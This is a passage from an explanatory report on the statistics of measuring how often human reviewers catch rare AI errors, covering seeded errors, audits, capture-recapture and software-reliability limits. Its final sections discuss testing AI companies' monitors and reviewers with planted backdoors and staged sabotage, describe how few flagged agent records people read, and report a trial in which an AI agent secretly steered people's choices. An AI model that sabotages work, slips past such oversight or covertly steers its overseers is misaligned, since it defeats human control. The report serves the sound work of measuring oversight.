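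Both differences had looked publishable, but neither was significant after the adjustment for files. Correcting for Kwon's four comparisons alone would also have made them non-significant. The versions may still differ in quality, because eight files are too few to detect a moderate difference. Kwon estimates that a suitable study needs 12 to 25 files, and that running the same eight files more often would not help.

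The case is a limited guide to people. The reviewers were AI models, the work has a single author, and the effects that disappeared were Kwon's own, which nobody had published as established findings. But the arithmetic would be the same for three clerks who each checked the same eight wrong invoices.

### Margins in existing experiments

Applied to experiments with people, these calculations give wide margins:

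| Study | People | Errors or targets each | Share caught | Margin if responses are independent | Margin if the within-person correlation is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foroughi and colleagues, 2023, automation's miss | 73 | 1 | 34% | about 11 points | about 11 points |
| Dissanayake and colleagues, silent defects | 36 | about 2 | 39% | about 11 points | about 12 points |
| Fleck and Mitroff, 2% prevalence, no correction | 10 | 20 | 69% | about 6 points | about 14 points |

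Fleck and Mitroff's study is the most precise in the table before the correlation is included and the least precise afterward, because it had only ten participants. At this correlation, their responses to 200 rare targets give only about as much precision as 42 independent responses.

Estimating the catch rate for the automation's miss to within 5 percentage points would take about 345 people, and the result would still apply only to that miss. If responses to the same error had a correlation of 0.2, 73 responses would provide as much information as about 4.7 independent ones, and adding participants could never raise that number above 5. An experiment with a single error cannot estimate this correlation, so its published interval cannot account for it. Catch rates differed greatly across Dissanayake and colleagues' tasks, which is some evidence that the correlation is large.

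In the email experiment, each participant in the 1 percent condition saw three attacks. If each person's responses to different attacks were independent, it would take 129 participants to reach 385 attacks. If those responses had a correlation of 0.2, it would take 180 participants to get the same precision. At an attack rate of 0.1 percent, most participants would see no attacks.

### Not knowing which outputs are wrong

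These calculations assume that the researcher knows which outputs are wrong. That is true in a laboratory task, but in ordinary work nobody has a list of the AI's errors. If the clerk stops 50 wrong invoices in a season, the records include those 50 but not the errors the clerk missed, which look like correct invoices until a supplier complains or someone checks again.

Suppose the AI made 100 errors, the clerk caught 50 of them, and an auditor rechecks every invoice that the clerk approved. If the auditor finds 30 of the 50 missed errors, the firm knows of 80 errors, and the clerk's catch rate appears to be 63 percent instead of 50. If the auditor tends to overlook the same subtle errors as the clerk and finds only 10 of the 50, the catch rate appears to be 83 percent. The audit roughly doubles the reviewing work and still overestimates the clerk's catch rate.

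Second checkers do miss this much. *To Err Is Human (2025)* describes an AI checker that looks for mistakes in published AI papers. The researchers inserted 90 mistakes into papers, and the checker found 60 percent of them. It did best on formulas (66.7 percent) and worst on cross-references (53.8 percent), but with only 90 mistakes in four categories, this ranking could be due to chance. People who reviewed the checker's reports on 60 papers confirmed 263 of 316 suspected mistakes. They reviewed only what the checker had flagged, so they could not tell how many real mistakes it had missed.

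A firm can avoid the audit by preparing an answer key in advance, for example by having two accountants code a batch of invoices independently. But keys contain mistakes, and these matter more as the AI improves. If, for illustration, the key is wrong on 0.5 percent of invoices and the AI is nearly always right, almost all of the key's mistakes fall on invoices the AI coded correctly, and those invoices get counted as AI errors.

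Suppose that the clerk truly catches 50 percent of errors at every level of accuracy and wrongly rejects 1 percent of correct invoices. For 10,000 invoices, the study would find:

| AI error rate per invoice | Real errors | Correct proposals that the key marks as errors | Catch rate the study reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 45 | 48% |
| 1% | 100 | 50 | 34% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 50 | 9% |

In the last row, five out of six supposed errors are correct proposals, so the clerk's sensible approvals of them count as misses. The study would also put the AI's error rate at 0.6 percent, six times the true figure. The reported catch rate falls steeply as errors become rarer, as the low-prevalence effect predicts, even though the clerk's performance never changes. Anyone who finds such a decline in workplace data therefore has to rule out mistakes in the key as the cause.

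The bias could be smaller if the key's mistakes are on ambiguous invoices, which a clerk is more likely to question. It could also be in the opposite direction if accountants prepared the key after seeing the AI's proposals, because they might have accepted some wrong ones, and those errors would be missing from the study.

A panel could solve much of the problem with little work by re-examining only the invoices where the AI and the key disagree. At an error rate of 0.1 percent, they disagree on only about 60 of the 10,000 invoices, so the panel could study each one at length. The panel would not see invoices where the AI and the key agree on a wrong answer, and such shared mistakes may not be rare for a language model that learned from the same guidance as the accountants.

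Kwon's study had both difficulties. One of the eight files had no clean copy to compare with the planted defect, so the answer had to be inferred from what the AI systems had reported. To check the automatic scoring, a second AI model re-examined 40 of the scorer's decisions and agreed with all of them. But two models can make the same mistakes, and even if the second model was always right, 40 agreements are consistent with a scorer error rate as high as about 7 percent.

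### When no error has appeared

That 7 percent comes from the "rule of three". If an event has not occurred in n independent trials, the upper end of the 95 percent interval for its rate is about 3/n. With a true rate of p, the chance of seeing no events in n trials is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−pn). This falls to 5 percent when pn is about 3, so a higher rate would probably have produced at least one event.

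In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule, for samples larger than 30, to surgeons reporting a series of operations with no deaths or complications. A surgeon with 100 such operations can't rule out a complication rate of 3 percent.

Under the rule, if the clerk's employer checks 3,000 AI proposals and finds no mistakes, it can be fairly confident that the AI's error rate is below 0.1 percent. The 352 clean drafts in Lijo's model follow from the same reasoning. The rule also applies to a reviewer's miss rate. A reviewer who has caught all of 40 errors could still be missing up to 7.5 percent of errors. Showing that reviewers catch at least 99 percent takes 300 errors without a miss, which means reviewing about 300,000 items when the AI is wrong on one in a thousand.

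A test may also turn up errors even when the claim is true. If the real error rate is 0.05 percent, the chance of finding no errors in 3,000 proposals is only about 22 percent. Most firms testing such an AI would find at least one error and would need a larger sample to show that the rate is below 0.1 percent.

The limit of 3/n is a cautious figure, and an employer who treats it as the best estimate can make poor decisions. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is better to be "candid than conservative" and to use all existing knowledge of the risk. Suppose the clerk has checked 300 invoices and found no errors. The upper limit is 1 percent, which is above the 0.5 percent at which checking starts to pay for itself, so a firm using that limit as its estimate would keep checking. A firm that initially considered every error rate equally likely would now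 expect a rate of about 0.33 percent and would stop. A firm that knew the previous version had been wrong on 0.8 percent of invoices would probably expect a higher rate. With only 300 invoices, the decision depends largely on what the firm believed beforehand.

Estimates also become more cautious when a firm combines several upper limits, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. Multiplying an upper limit of 0.1 percent for the AI's error rate by one of 7.5 percent for the share of errors missed gives an upper limit of 0.0075 percent for escaped errors. Both samples would have to be unlucky for the true rate to be that high, so the combined limit is much more pessimistic than either limit alone.

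### Failure rates too low to test

Engineers faced an extreme version of this problem with software that must almost never fail, such as aircraft controls. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system required to have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this requirement fails about once every 10 billion hours on average. Testing one copy until its first failure would take about 1.14 million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. A single failure would also be too little data for a reliable estimate.

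They then examined two ways around the obstacle. One is to record how the failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs, then extend the trend. For one program they analysed, the trend implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to make it reliable enough, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing. The other way is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails independently on one input in a million, two of them will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion.

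The whole gain depends on failures being independent. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than independence would predict. Experiments on moderately reliable software can show that an assumption of independence is false, but they can't confirm independence at failure rates too low to observe.

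A person who reviews AI output is in a similar position to a second version of the program. If p is measured on the AI alone and c in a separate experiment, p(1 − c) gives the share of items with errors that escape review only if reviewers catch the AI's real errors as often as they caught the experimental ones. If the errors a very good AI still makes are ones people also overlook, the product will be too low, much as it was for the programs.

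Without that assumption, the multiplication saves no work. Suppose a hospital wants to show that no more than one output in 100,000 contains an error that escapes review. By the rule of three, it needs 300,000 reviewed outputs with no escapes. If the AI's error rate is 0.1 percent, the hospital could instead show that reviewers catch 99 percent of errors. That requires 300 errors, which also take 300,000 outputs to collect. Seeding errors would be faster, provided that reviewers treat them like real ones.

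Some engineers were less pessimistic about software in general. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that measuring reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in every case. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, described the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically as "relatively modest". An AI error rate of 0.1 percent is well within those levels. At one invoice a minute, the AI makes a mistake about every 17 hours, and Butler and Finelli define low reliability as failing more often than once in 1,000 hours.

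Measuring the AI's own error rate at this level is therefore feasible, especially as a computer can produce 385,000 proposals quickly. In Butler and Finelli's example of fast testing, each test takes a tenth of a second. A system that handles ten inputs a second would need over a million years of testing to meet their requirement, but one that handles a single input a day would need about 1.3 years. They add that someone must also decide whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than running the program.

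There is no such shortcut for measuring the catch rate, because the test measures the reviewers themselves. Reviewers working at ten times their normal speed would finish the 385,000 items in about 640 hours, but the result would be the catch rate of people who spend six seconds on each invoice.

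## Study designs that measure catch rates for rare errors

To measure a catch rate, researchers need to know where the errors are, and they need reviewers to behave as they would at work. If an AI is wrong 0.1 percent of the time, it takes about 6,400 hours of review to encounter 385 errors. Designs that take less time are less realistic or depend on an assumption, and most of them tend to overestimate the catch rate.

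### Test images in airport baggage

Real bombs and guns almost never turn up in luggage, so many airports already test screeners during live work with threat image projection, software that adds a pre-recorded X-ray image of a weapon to the image of a passenger's bag. The screener decides whether the bag contains a threat and gets feedback on the projected ones. The airport records each screener's hit rate, the share of projected items they found. At many European airports, screeners whose hit rate is below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

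*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports a hit rate of 88 percent at one European airport and cites earlier studies that found about 80 and 90 percent. These rates are far above the 27 percent that Airport Scanner players managed for the rarest items. Professional skill may explain part of the gap, but the main purpose of projection is to make threats more common so that screeners find more of them. The 88 percent is therefore the catch rate of screeners who see projected threats regularly, and it doesn't show how many real threats they would find without the projections.

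Projected threats can also be easier to find than real ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 projected images, with at least 12 ratings per image. The screeners judged that 24 percent had visible flaws, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and that 26 percent showed something no attacker would do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse. About a third had at least one of these problems. That share was 65 percent when the software projected the weapon onto loose items in a tray and 8 percent when it projected the weapon into a bag.

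Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that hit rates probably overstate how many real threats screeners detect. They still consider hit rates suitable for comparing screeners, because screeners who find more projected items also do better on a certification test. Similarly, an employer could use seeded invoices to learn which of two clerks is more careful without relying on either clerk's measured catch rate as an accurate figure.

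The software could avoid most unrealistic images by projecting weapons only into bags. Riz à Porta and colleagues advise against this, because screeners might then pay less attention to trays. Similarly, if a firm seeded only wrong account codes, its clerks would have little reason to look for duplicates.

### Planted scores on teaching videos

In *EduPanel*, a more recent study, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) built an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, such as factual accuracy and pacing, and planted errors in its scores. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 videos alone, then saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated their agreement with each score and could revise their own. The researchers had changed 34 of the AI's 120 scores by at least two points, and later dropped 8 of these as invalid. They warned participants that the AI could be wrong but did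 not mention the planted errors. About a quarter of the ratings analyzed (312 of 1,272) were of planted errors.

The experts disagreed with 44 percent of the planted scores and with 10 percent of the correct ones. They caught 29 percent of the two-point errors, 41 percent of the three-point errors and 55 percent of the four-point errors.

The 44 percent catch rate may not apply to real errors. Dong and colleagues kept only errors that an expert could verify from the video without outside knowledge, which made the test fairer but removed some of the hardest errors. One video placed DNA copying at the wrong stage of cell division, and all 12 experts accepted the explanation when they first scored it. The AI also made six large errors of its own among the scores that the researchers left unaltered, but these were excluded from the comparison, so the catch rate covers only planted errors.

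The estimate is also less precise than one based on 312 independent ratings, because each of the 12 experts rated all 26 errors. If the correlation between an expert's responses is 0.2, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way instead of 5 or 6.

The result also depends on how a study defines a catch. Dong and colleagues counted an error as caught if the expert gave the AI's score a low agreement rating. Yet the experts revised their own scores in only 21 percent of the ratings with a planted error, compared with 17 percent of the ratings where the AI was right. Keeping their own score was often right, because they had already scored the video without the AI. A clerk has no earlier answer, so noticing that a proposed account looks odd helps only if the clerk then changes it.

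### Seeding rarely enough

At one minute per item, reviewers would need about 6,400 hours to meet 385 errors from an AI that is wrong 0.1 percent of the time. If one item in five is a seeded error, they need only about 32 hours, but errors are then 200 times as common. People find a larger share of targets when targets are common, so a seeded study would probably overstate the share of the AI's errors that reviewers catch.

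The EduPanel results suggest how large this effect could be. On the scale used for the clerk, catching 44 percent of errors with 10 percent false alarms implies a sensitivity of about 1.1. If the experts' sensitivity stayed the same but rarer errors made them more reluctant to object, so that they objected to only 1 percent of correct scores, they would catch about 12 percent of the errors.

A study with many workers can plant far fewer errors per worker. If 385 clerks in different firms use the same AI, its vendor could place one wrong proposal among each clerk's 10,000 invoices for the season. The error rate that clerks experience would rise only from 0.1 to 0.11 percent. The 385 results would be enough to estimate the overall catch rate with a margin of error of 5 percentage points, and the extra work would total about six hours across all the firms. The design can't show how good any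 one clerk is at catching errors, and someone has to remove any planted errors that clerks approve before a firm acts on them.

Planting errors at a low rate doesn't make them realistic. One remedy is to measure the catch rate for each kind of error and weight it by how common that kind is in real output. If 80 percent of the AI's real errors in the video study were two points off, 15 percent three points and 5 percent four points, the experts' results would imply a catch rate of 32 percent rather than 44 percent. This works only for the kinds of error the researchers planted.

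The best errors to plant in a study are probably the AI's own mistakes. A firm could run an AI with a 0.1 percent error rate on 100,000 old invoices whose correct accounts are already known, which would produce about 100 real errors to reuse. Errors found through complaints are a poorer source because someone was able to notice them.

### Seeding at several rates

Researchers can also measure the catch rate at several error rates and extrapolate to error rates too low to test in practice. They might give separate groups of reviewers items of which 20, 5, 1 or 0.2 percent are wrong, then fit a curve to the four catch rates. The groups have to be separate because people seem to carry their level of trust from one system to another.

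Suppose participants review 40,000 items in total, which takes about 670 hours at one item a minute. The researchers could give every group the same number of items, or vary the number so that every group sees the same number of errors. The margins below assume independent responses and the S-shaped curve from the search experiments, in which people catch 75 percent of errors when 10 percent of items contain one and 48 percent when 1 percent do.

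| Share of items that are wrong | Errors if items are equal (10,000 per group) | Margin | Items if errors are equal (64 per group) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 2 points | 320 | 10 points |
| 5% | 500 | 4 points | 1,280 | 11 points |
| 1% | 100 | 10 points | 6,400 | 12 points |
| 0.2% | 20 | 20 points | 32,000 | 11 points |

If the study uses the same number of items at each error rate, its estimate is very precise at 20 percent, where precision isn't needed, and very imprecise at 0.2 percent. If it uses the same number of errors at each rate, four-fifths of the items go to the lowest rate. Both designs still give almost the same result for an AI that is wrong 0.1 percent of the time. The catch rate estimated from the curve is 22 percent, with an interval of about 15 to 32 percent for equal items and 14 to 33 percent for equal errors.

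A researcher who fully trusted the curve would not test an error rate of 0.2 percent. Testing 4,000 items at 20 percent and 36,000 at 1 percent would narrow the interval for the catch rate at a 0.1 percent error rate to about 16 to 30 percent. The narrower interval is misleading, though, because the study would have no data on error rates below 1 percent. The group at 0.2 percent needs many items, but it tests the curve, and this is the better reason to give each group the same number of errors.

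Even with that group, estimates for error rates below 0.2 percent depend on the assumption that the odds of a catch keep following the curve, falling by about 30 percent each time the error rate halves. If clerks stopped checking once the error rate fell below 0.15 percent, because checking was no longer worth the effort, all four groups could still fit the curve perfectly. The curve would then predict a catch rate of 22 percent at an error rate of 0.1 percent, when the true catch rate was zero. If the catch rate instead leveled off at 29 percent, the curve's prediction of 8 percent at an error rate of 0.01 percent would be much too low.

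Most reviewers also can't learn how rare errors are in one day's work. The researchers could tell each group its error rate, but they would then be measuring the effect of being told as much as the effect of experience.

### One error per person

Researchers can also spend a study's budget on many reviewers who each see one error. If each session had 1,000 items and errors occurred at random at a rate of 0.1 percent, 37 percent of reviewers would see no errors and 26 percent would see more than one. Placing exactly one error in each session gives researchers a result from every reviewer.

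Most of the time saved comes from shorter sessions. If each of 385 people checks 100 correct items and then a wrong one, the study takes about 650 hours. But even an AI that is wrong 1 percent of the time will often get 100 items in a row right. The study therefore measures how people respond to their first error after a short run of correct items, which describes a new user better than someone who has used the AI for a year.

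Researchers could vary how many correct items people check before the error, to test whether longer runs lower the catch rate more. One group could check 50 correct items first, another 200 and a third 800. Distinguishing a catch rate of 50 percent from one of 40 percent would take about 390 people per group, and the three groups together would work for about 6,800 hours. Each person could take part only once, because noticing one error makes the next less surprising.

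A study also needs many different errors, because testing many people on a single error gives little information about other errors. Giving each of the 385 people one of 77 errors, with five people per error, would produce a margin of error of about 7 percentage points if responses to the same error have a correlation of 0.2. This would add no reviewing time.

### Games with millions of players

A very popular game can supply enough rare targets without seeding. The Association for Psychological Science puts the data from the game Airport Scanner at about 200 million trials. An item that appeared in one of every 100,000 bags would come up about 2,000 times, enough to estimate its catch rate to within roughly 2 percentage points. Stephen Mitroff, one of the researchers, later had data from about 1.5 billion trials and said his team had replicated the effect of very rare items several times.

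Extra trials reduce chance error but not bias, which can arise when players who lose interest stop playing. The replications used the same game, so they would reproduce any error caused by its low stakes or its many bags with forbidden items. A few hundred seeded errors in real work would probably give a better estimate of how office workers check AI output than a billion rounds of a game.

### Auditing what reviewers approved

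A firm can look for real errors that got past the reviewer instead of planting its own. It draws a random sample of approved items, has careful people check them and scales up the number of errors they find to estimate the total.

Li, Sha and Chen (2026) used this method in *TensorBound* to find reports of failures in which the software that runs AI models loses track of which stored data belongs to which calculation. AI models screened 7,509 public records and excluded 6,729. People then examined the remaining 780 and confirmed 264 failures. Here people audited an AI reviewer, but the same arithmetic applies to auditing a clerk's approvals.

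To find out how many failures the AI had wrongly excluded, Li and colleagues drew 600 of the 6,729 exclusions at random. Two people judged each record without seeing the AI's decision or each other's, and then settled their disagreements. They found 4 failures. The calculation has two steps:

- Estimated failures among all exclusions: 6,729 × 4/600, or about 45. The 95 percent interval runs from 14 to 111.
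- Estimated share of all failures that the screening kept: 264/(264 + 45), or about 85 percent. The interval runs from 70 to 95 percent.

The intervals are wide because the estimate depends on only 4 failures. A fifth would have raised the estimate from 45 to 56.

Li and colleagues had set a target of at least 95 percent correct exclusions, and the audit comfortably met it. The target was too easy for this purpose, because the AI could have met it while missing about 336 failures, more than the 264 it kept.

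The auditors may also have missed some failures in their sample. If they noticed half of the failures, the true number of wrong exclusions would be about 90, and the screening would have kept 75 percent of failures. The two auditors agreed on 592 of the 600 records before discussion, but nearly all of those were clear negatives. On each of the other 8, one auditor saw a failure and the other did not. They ended with 4 failures, so they independently agreed on at most 4. Li and colleagues have not released the individual judgements, so nobody else can check how difficult these cases were.

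An audit can estimate the clerk's catch rate roughly at 99 percent accuracy, but it reveals very little at 99.9 percent. If the clerk stops 70 of 100 errors and the firm audits 600 of the 9,930 approved invoices, the audit would typically find about 2 of the 30 errors that escaped. That implies 33 escaped errors, but the interval runs from roughly 4 to 120, so the clerk's catch rate could be anywhere from 37 to 95 percent. At 99.9 percent accuracy, the clerk might stop 7 of 10 errors. The audit would then most likely find none, which is consistent with as many as 50 escaped errors and a catch rate as low as 12 percent.

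### Sampling the suspicious items more heavily

Auditors can learn more from the same effort by sampling suspicious items at a higher rate, provided they know each item's chance of selection. Each sampled item that had a one-in-ten chance then counts as ten items in the estimate.

If 27 of the clerk's 30 escaped errors were among 430 foreign or unusually large invoices, the firm could audit 220 of those and 380 of the 9,500 routine ones. Each error found in the first group would represent about 2 escaped errors, and each one found in the second would represent 25. The audit would typically find about 14 errors in the first group and none in the second, which gives an estimate of 27 escaped errors. The estimate's standard error would be about 10 errors, compared with 22 for a simple random sample of 600 invoices.

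In about one audit in nine, though, the sample would include one of the three errors among routine invoices, and the estimate would jump by 25. The estimates would still be right on average. If the firm never audited routine invoices, it would avoid these jumps but would always count their errors as zero.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, used weighted sampling to study medical AI. They replayed patients' records in stages and had AI systems recommend tests and treatments at each stage, which produced 1,289 sequences of decisions. An AI judge rated every decision for possible harm. People with clinical backgrounds then rated 300 complete sequences, chosen so that those the judge had flagged were more likely to be included. Senior physicians settled the largest disagreements.

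The weights correct for a sample that contained too many flagged cases. After weighting, 23.5 percent of decisions were potentially unsafe by the physicians' standard, while the judge had put the figure at 50 percent. Weighting does not resolve disagreement about what counts as an error. In a pilot, ten annotators rated the same 50 decisions for moderate or severe harm, and their agreement was only 0.16 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An audit of AI-written medical advice could therefore produce quite different catch rates depending on who the auditors are. Chen and colleagues treat this dependence as part of the result and report whose standard they used.

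### Estimating unseen errors from two reviews

Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The method is called capture-recapture, and it also works for errors that two people look for separately. If one reviewer finds a errors, another finds b, and m of these are the same, the estimated total is

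a × b / m.

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 invoices are wrong. One clerk finds 60 of the errors, another finds 50, and 30 of these are the same. The estimated total number of errors is 60 × 50/30, or 100, which is correct. The first clerk's catch rate is the share of the second clerk's finds that the first clerk also found, 30 out of 50. Researchers only need to confirm that the errors the clerks found are real, so they don't need an answer key for all 10,000 invoices.

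The formula assumes that an error the first clerk misses is no harder than average for the second to find. Suppose 50 of the errors are obvious and 50 are subtle. The first clerk catches 90 percent of the obvious ones and 30 percent of the subtle ones, and the second catches 80 and 20 percent. They still find 60 and 50 errors, but on average they have 39 in common, because both find mostly the obvious ones. The estimated total falls to 77, and the first clerk's catch rate appears to be 78 percent when it is actually 60.

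If neither clerk can see the subtle errors, for instance because the evidence is in a contract that neither opens, the first finds 45 errors and the second finds 40, with 36 in common. The estimate is 50, half the true number, and the mistake can't be detected from the data.

Experiments on visual search give reason to expect shared blind spots. In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, Hulleman, Sergi and Wolfe (2026) had 22 people look for Ts among Ls and showed them each picture twice. When a picture contained one clearly visible T and one faint one, people missed the same T both times in 12.8 percent of cases, compared with the 6.8 percent expected by chance. When both Ts were clearly visible, the rate of repeated misses was consistent with chance.

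The same person looked both times, so two different reviewers might miss fewer of the same errors. But Hulleman and colleagues attribute the repeated misses to the letter being faint, and a letter that is faint for one person is usually faint for another. Two clerks who see the AI's plausible proposal before they check may miss even more of the same errors, since it could mislead them in the same way. Their reviews would be more independent if one of them coded the invoice without seeing the proposal.

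Dependence can also make the formula overestimate the number of errors. If one clerk concentrates on tax and the other on duplicates, for example, they will find few of the same errors, and the estimate will be too high.

At 99.9 percent accuracy, chance can also change the estimate a lot. With ten errors in the season, the two clerks might find 6 and 5 and have 3 in common, which gives the correct total of 10. With 2 in common the estimate is 15, with 4 it is 7.5, and with none there is no estimate. A second review of all 10,000 invoices also takes another 167 hours.

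### Asking AI companies to test their own reviewers

AI companies now use AI agents for much of their own research and programming, and people check only a tiny part of this work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes that companies plant flaws in their agents' work, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and measure the share that gets past both the AI systems monitoring the agents and the human reviewers. The companies would report this share to the government, in their published safety reports, or both.

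Pistillo and colleagues point to similar tests at the US Transportation Security Administration, which adds images of weapons to the X-rays its screeners see, and in clinical laboratories, which have to process samples whose results the regulator knows and they don't. Apollo Research has itself planted failures in records of agents' work to test the automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, so it has experience with the method and an interest in its adoption. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the human reviewers who come after those monitors. They acknowledge that such tests probably overstate real detection, since people behave differently when they suspect a test.

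Another suggested design is to plant flawed proposals among the decisions that a company reserves for people, such as whether to deploy a model, and to report how many of the flawed ones they reject. The paper that suggests this cites a trial in which, 86 percent of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent was secretly favouring.

A single catch rate for the whole process would be a poor measure of the human reviewers. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week and that people read about 50 of them after further automatic filtering. If the monitors flagged 90 percent of planted flaws, the filter passed on 80 percent of those and people recognised half of the flaws they saw, the process would stop 36 percent of the flaws. A company with excellent reviewers and poor filters could get the same result, so companies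 would need to report results for each stage separately.

To measure the reviewers alone, the company would have to plant flaws among the 50 records they read each week. At five flaws a week, collecting 385 results would take 77 weeks, though about 20 weeks would be enough for a margin of error of 10 points. The shorter study is feasible, but it would measure reviewers who had come to expect a flaw in one record in ten.

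*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, an earlier paper by Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), suggests related measures. One is the share of an AI's staged sabotage attempts that a company's oversight catches. These attempts have to take place in an isolated copy of the company's systems, which makes them less realistic. Another is the share of randomly chosen AI outputs that turn out to have defects, reported separately for each level of human review. Chan and colleagues rate the feasibility of both as low to moderate, and warn that companies may define defects differently and that existing checks may be better at finding human mistakes than AI mistakes.

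Comparing defect rates across levels of review can also mislead, because companies presumably review their riskiest work most closely. Heavily reviewed code could then contain more defects than unreviewed code even if the reviewers were very good. Assigning the level of review at random would solve this problem. If the AI's error rate were 1 percent and review caught half of the errors, a company would need to audit about 4,700 reviewed outputs and 4,700 unreviewed ones to detect the difference reliably.

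The costs below are for an AI that is wrong on 0.1 percent of items, at one item a minute:

| Design | What it estimates | Cost | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors in 20% of items | Catch rate when errors are common | 32 hours for a 5-point margin | Catch rate too high, because errors are 200 times as common as in real work |
| One seeded error per reviewer per season | Average catch rate in live work | 385 reviewers, about 6 extra hours | Seeds may be easier or harder than real errors |
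| Seeding at four rates | Catch rate at each rate and a forecast below the lowest | About 670 hours for an interval of 14 to 33% | The curve may have the wrong shape below 0.2% |
| One error per person after 100 correct items | Share of people who catch a first error | 385 people, about 650 hours | The clean run is short and people may expect a test |
| Very large game | Catch rate for rare targets among common ones | Little, if the game's developer shares its data | Players and stakes differ from those at work |
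| Random audit of 600 approved items | Number of escaped errors | 10 hours, usually too few to find any error | Catch rate too high if auditors miss the same errors |
| Two full reviews with capture-recapture | Total number of errors | 167 extra hours per 10,000 items | Catch rate too high if reviewers share blind spots |
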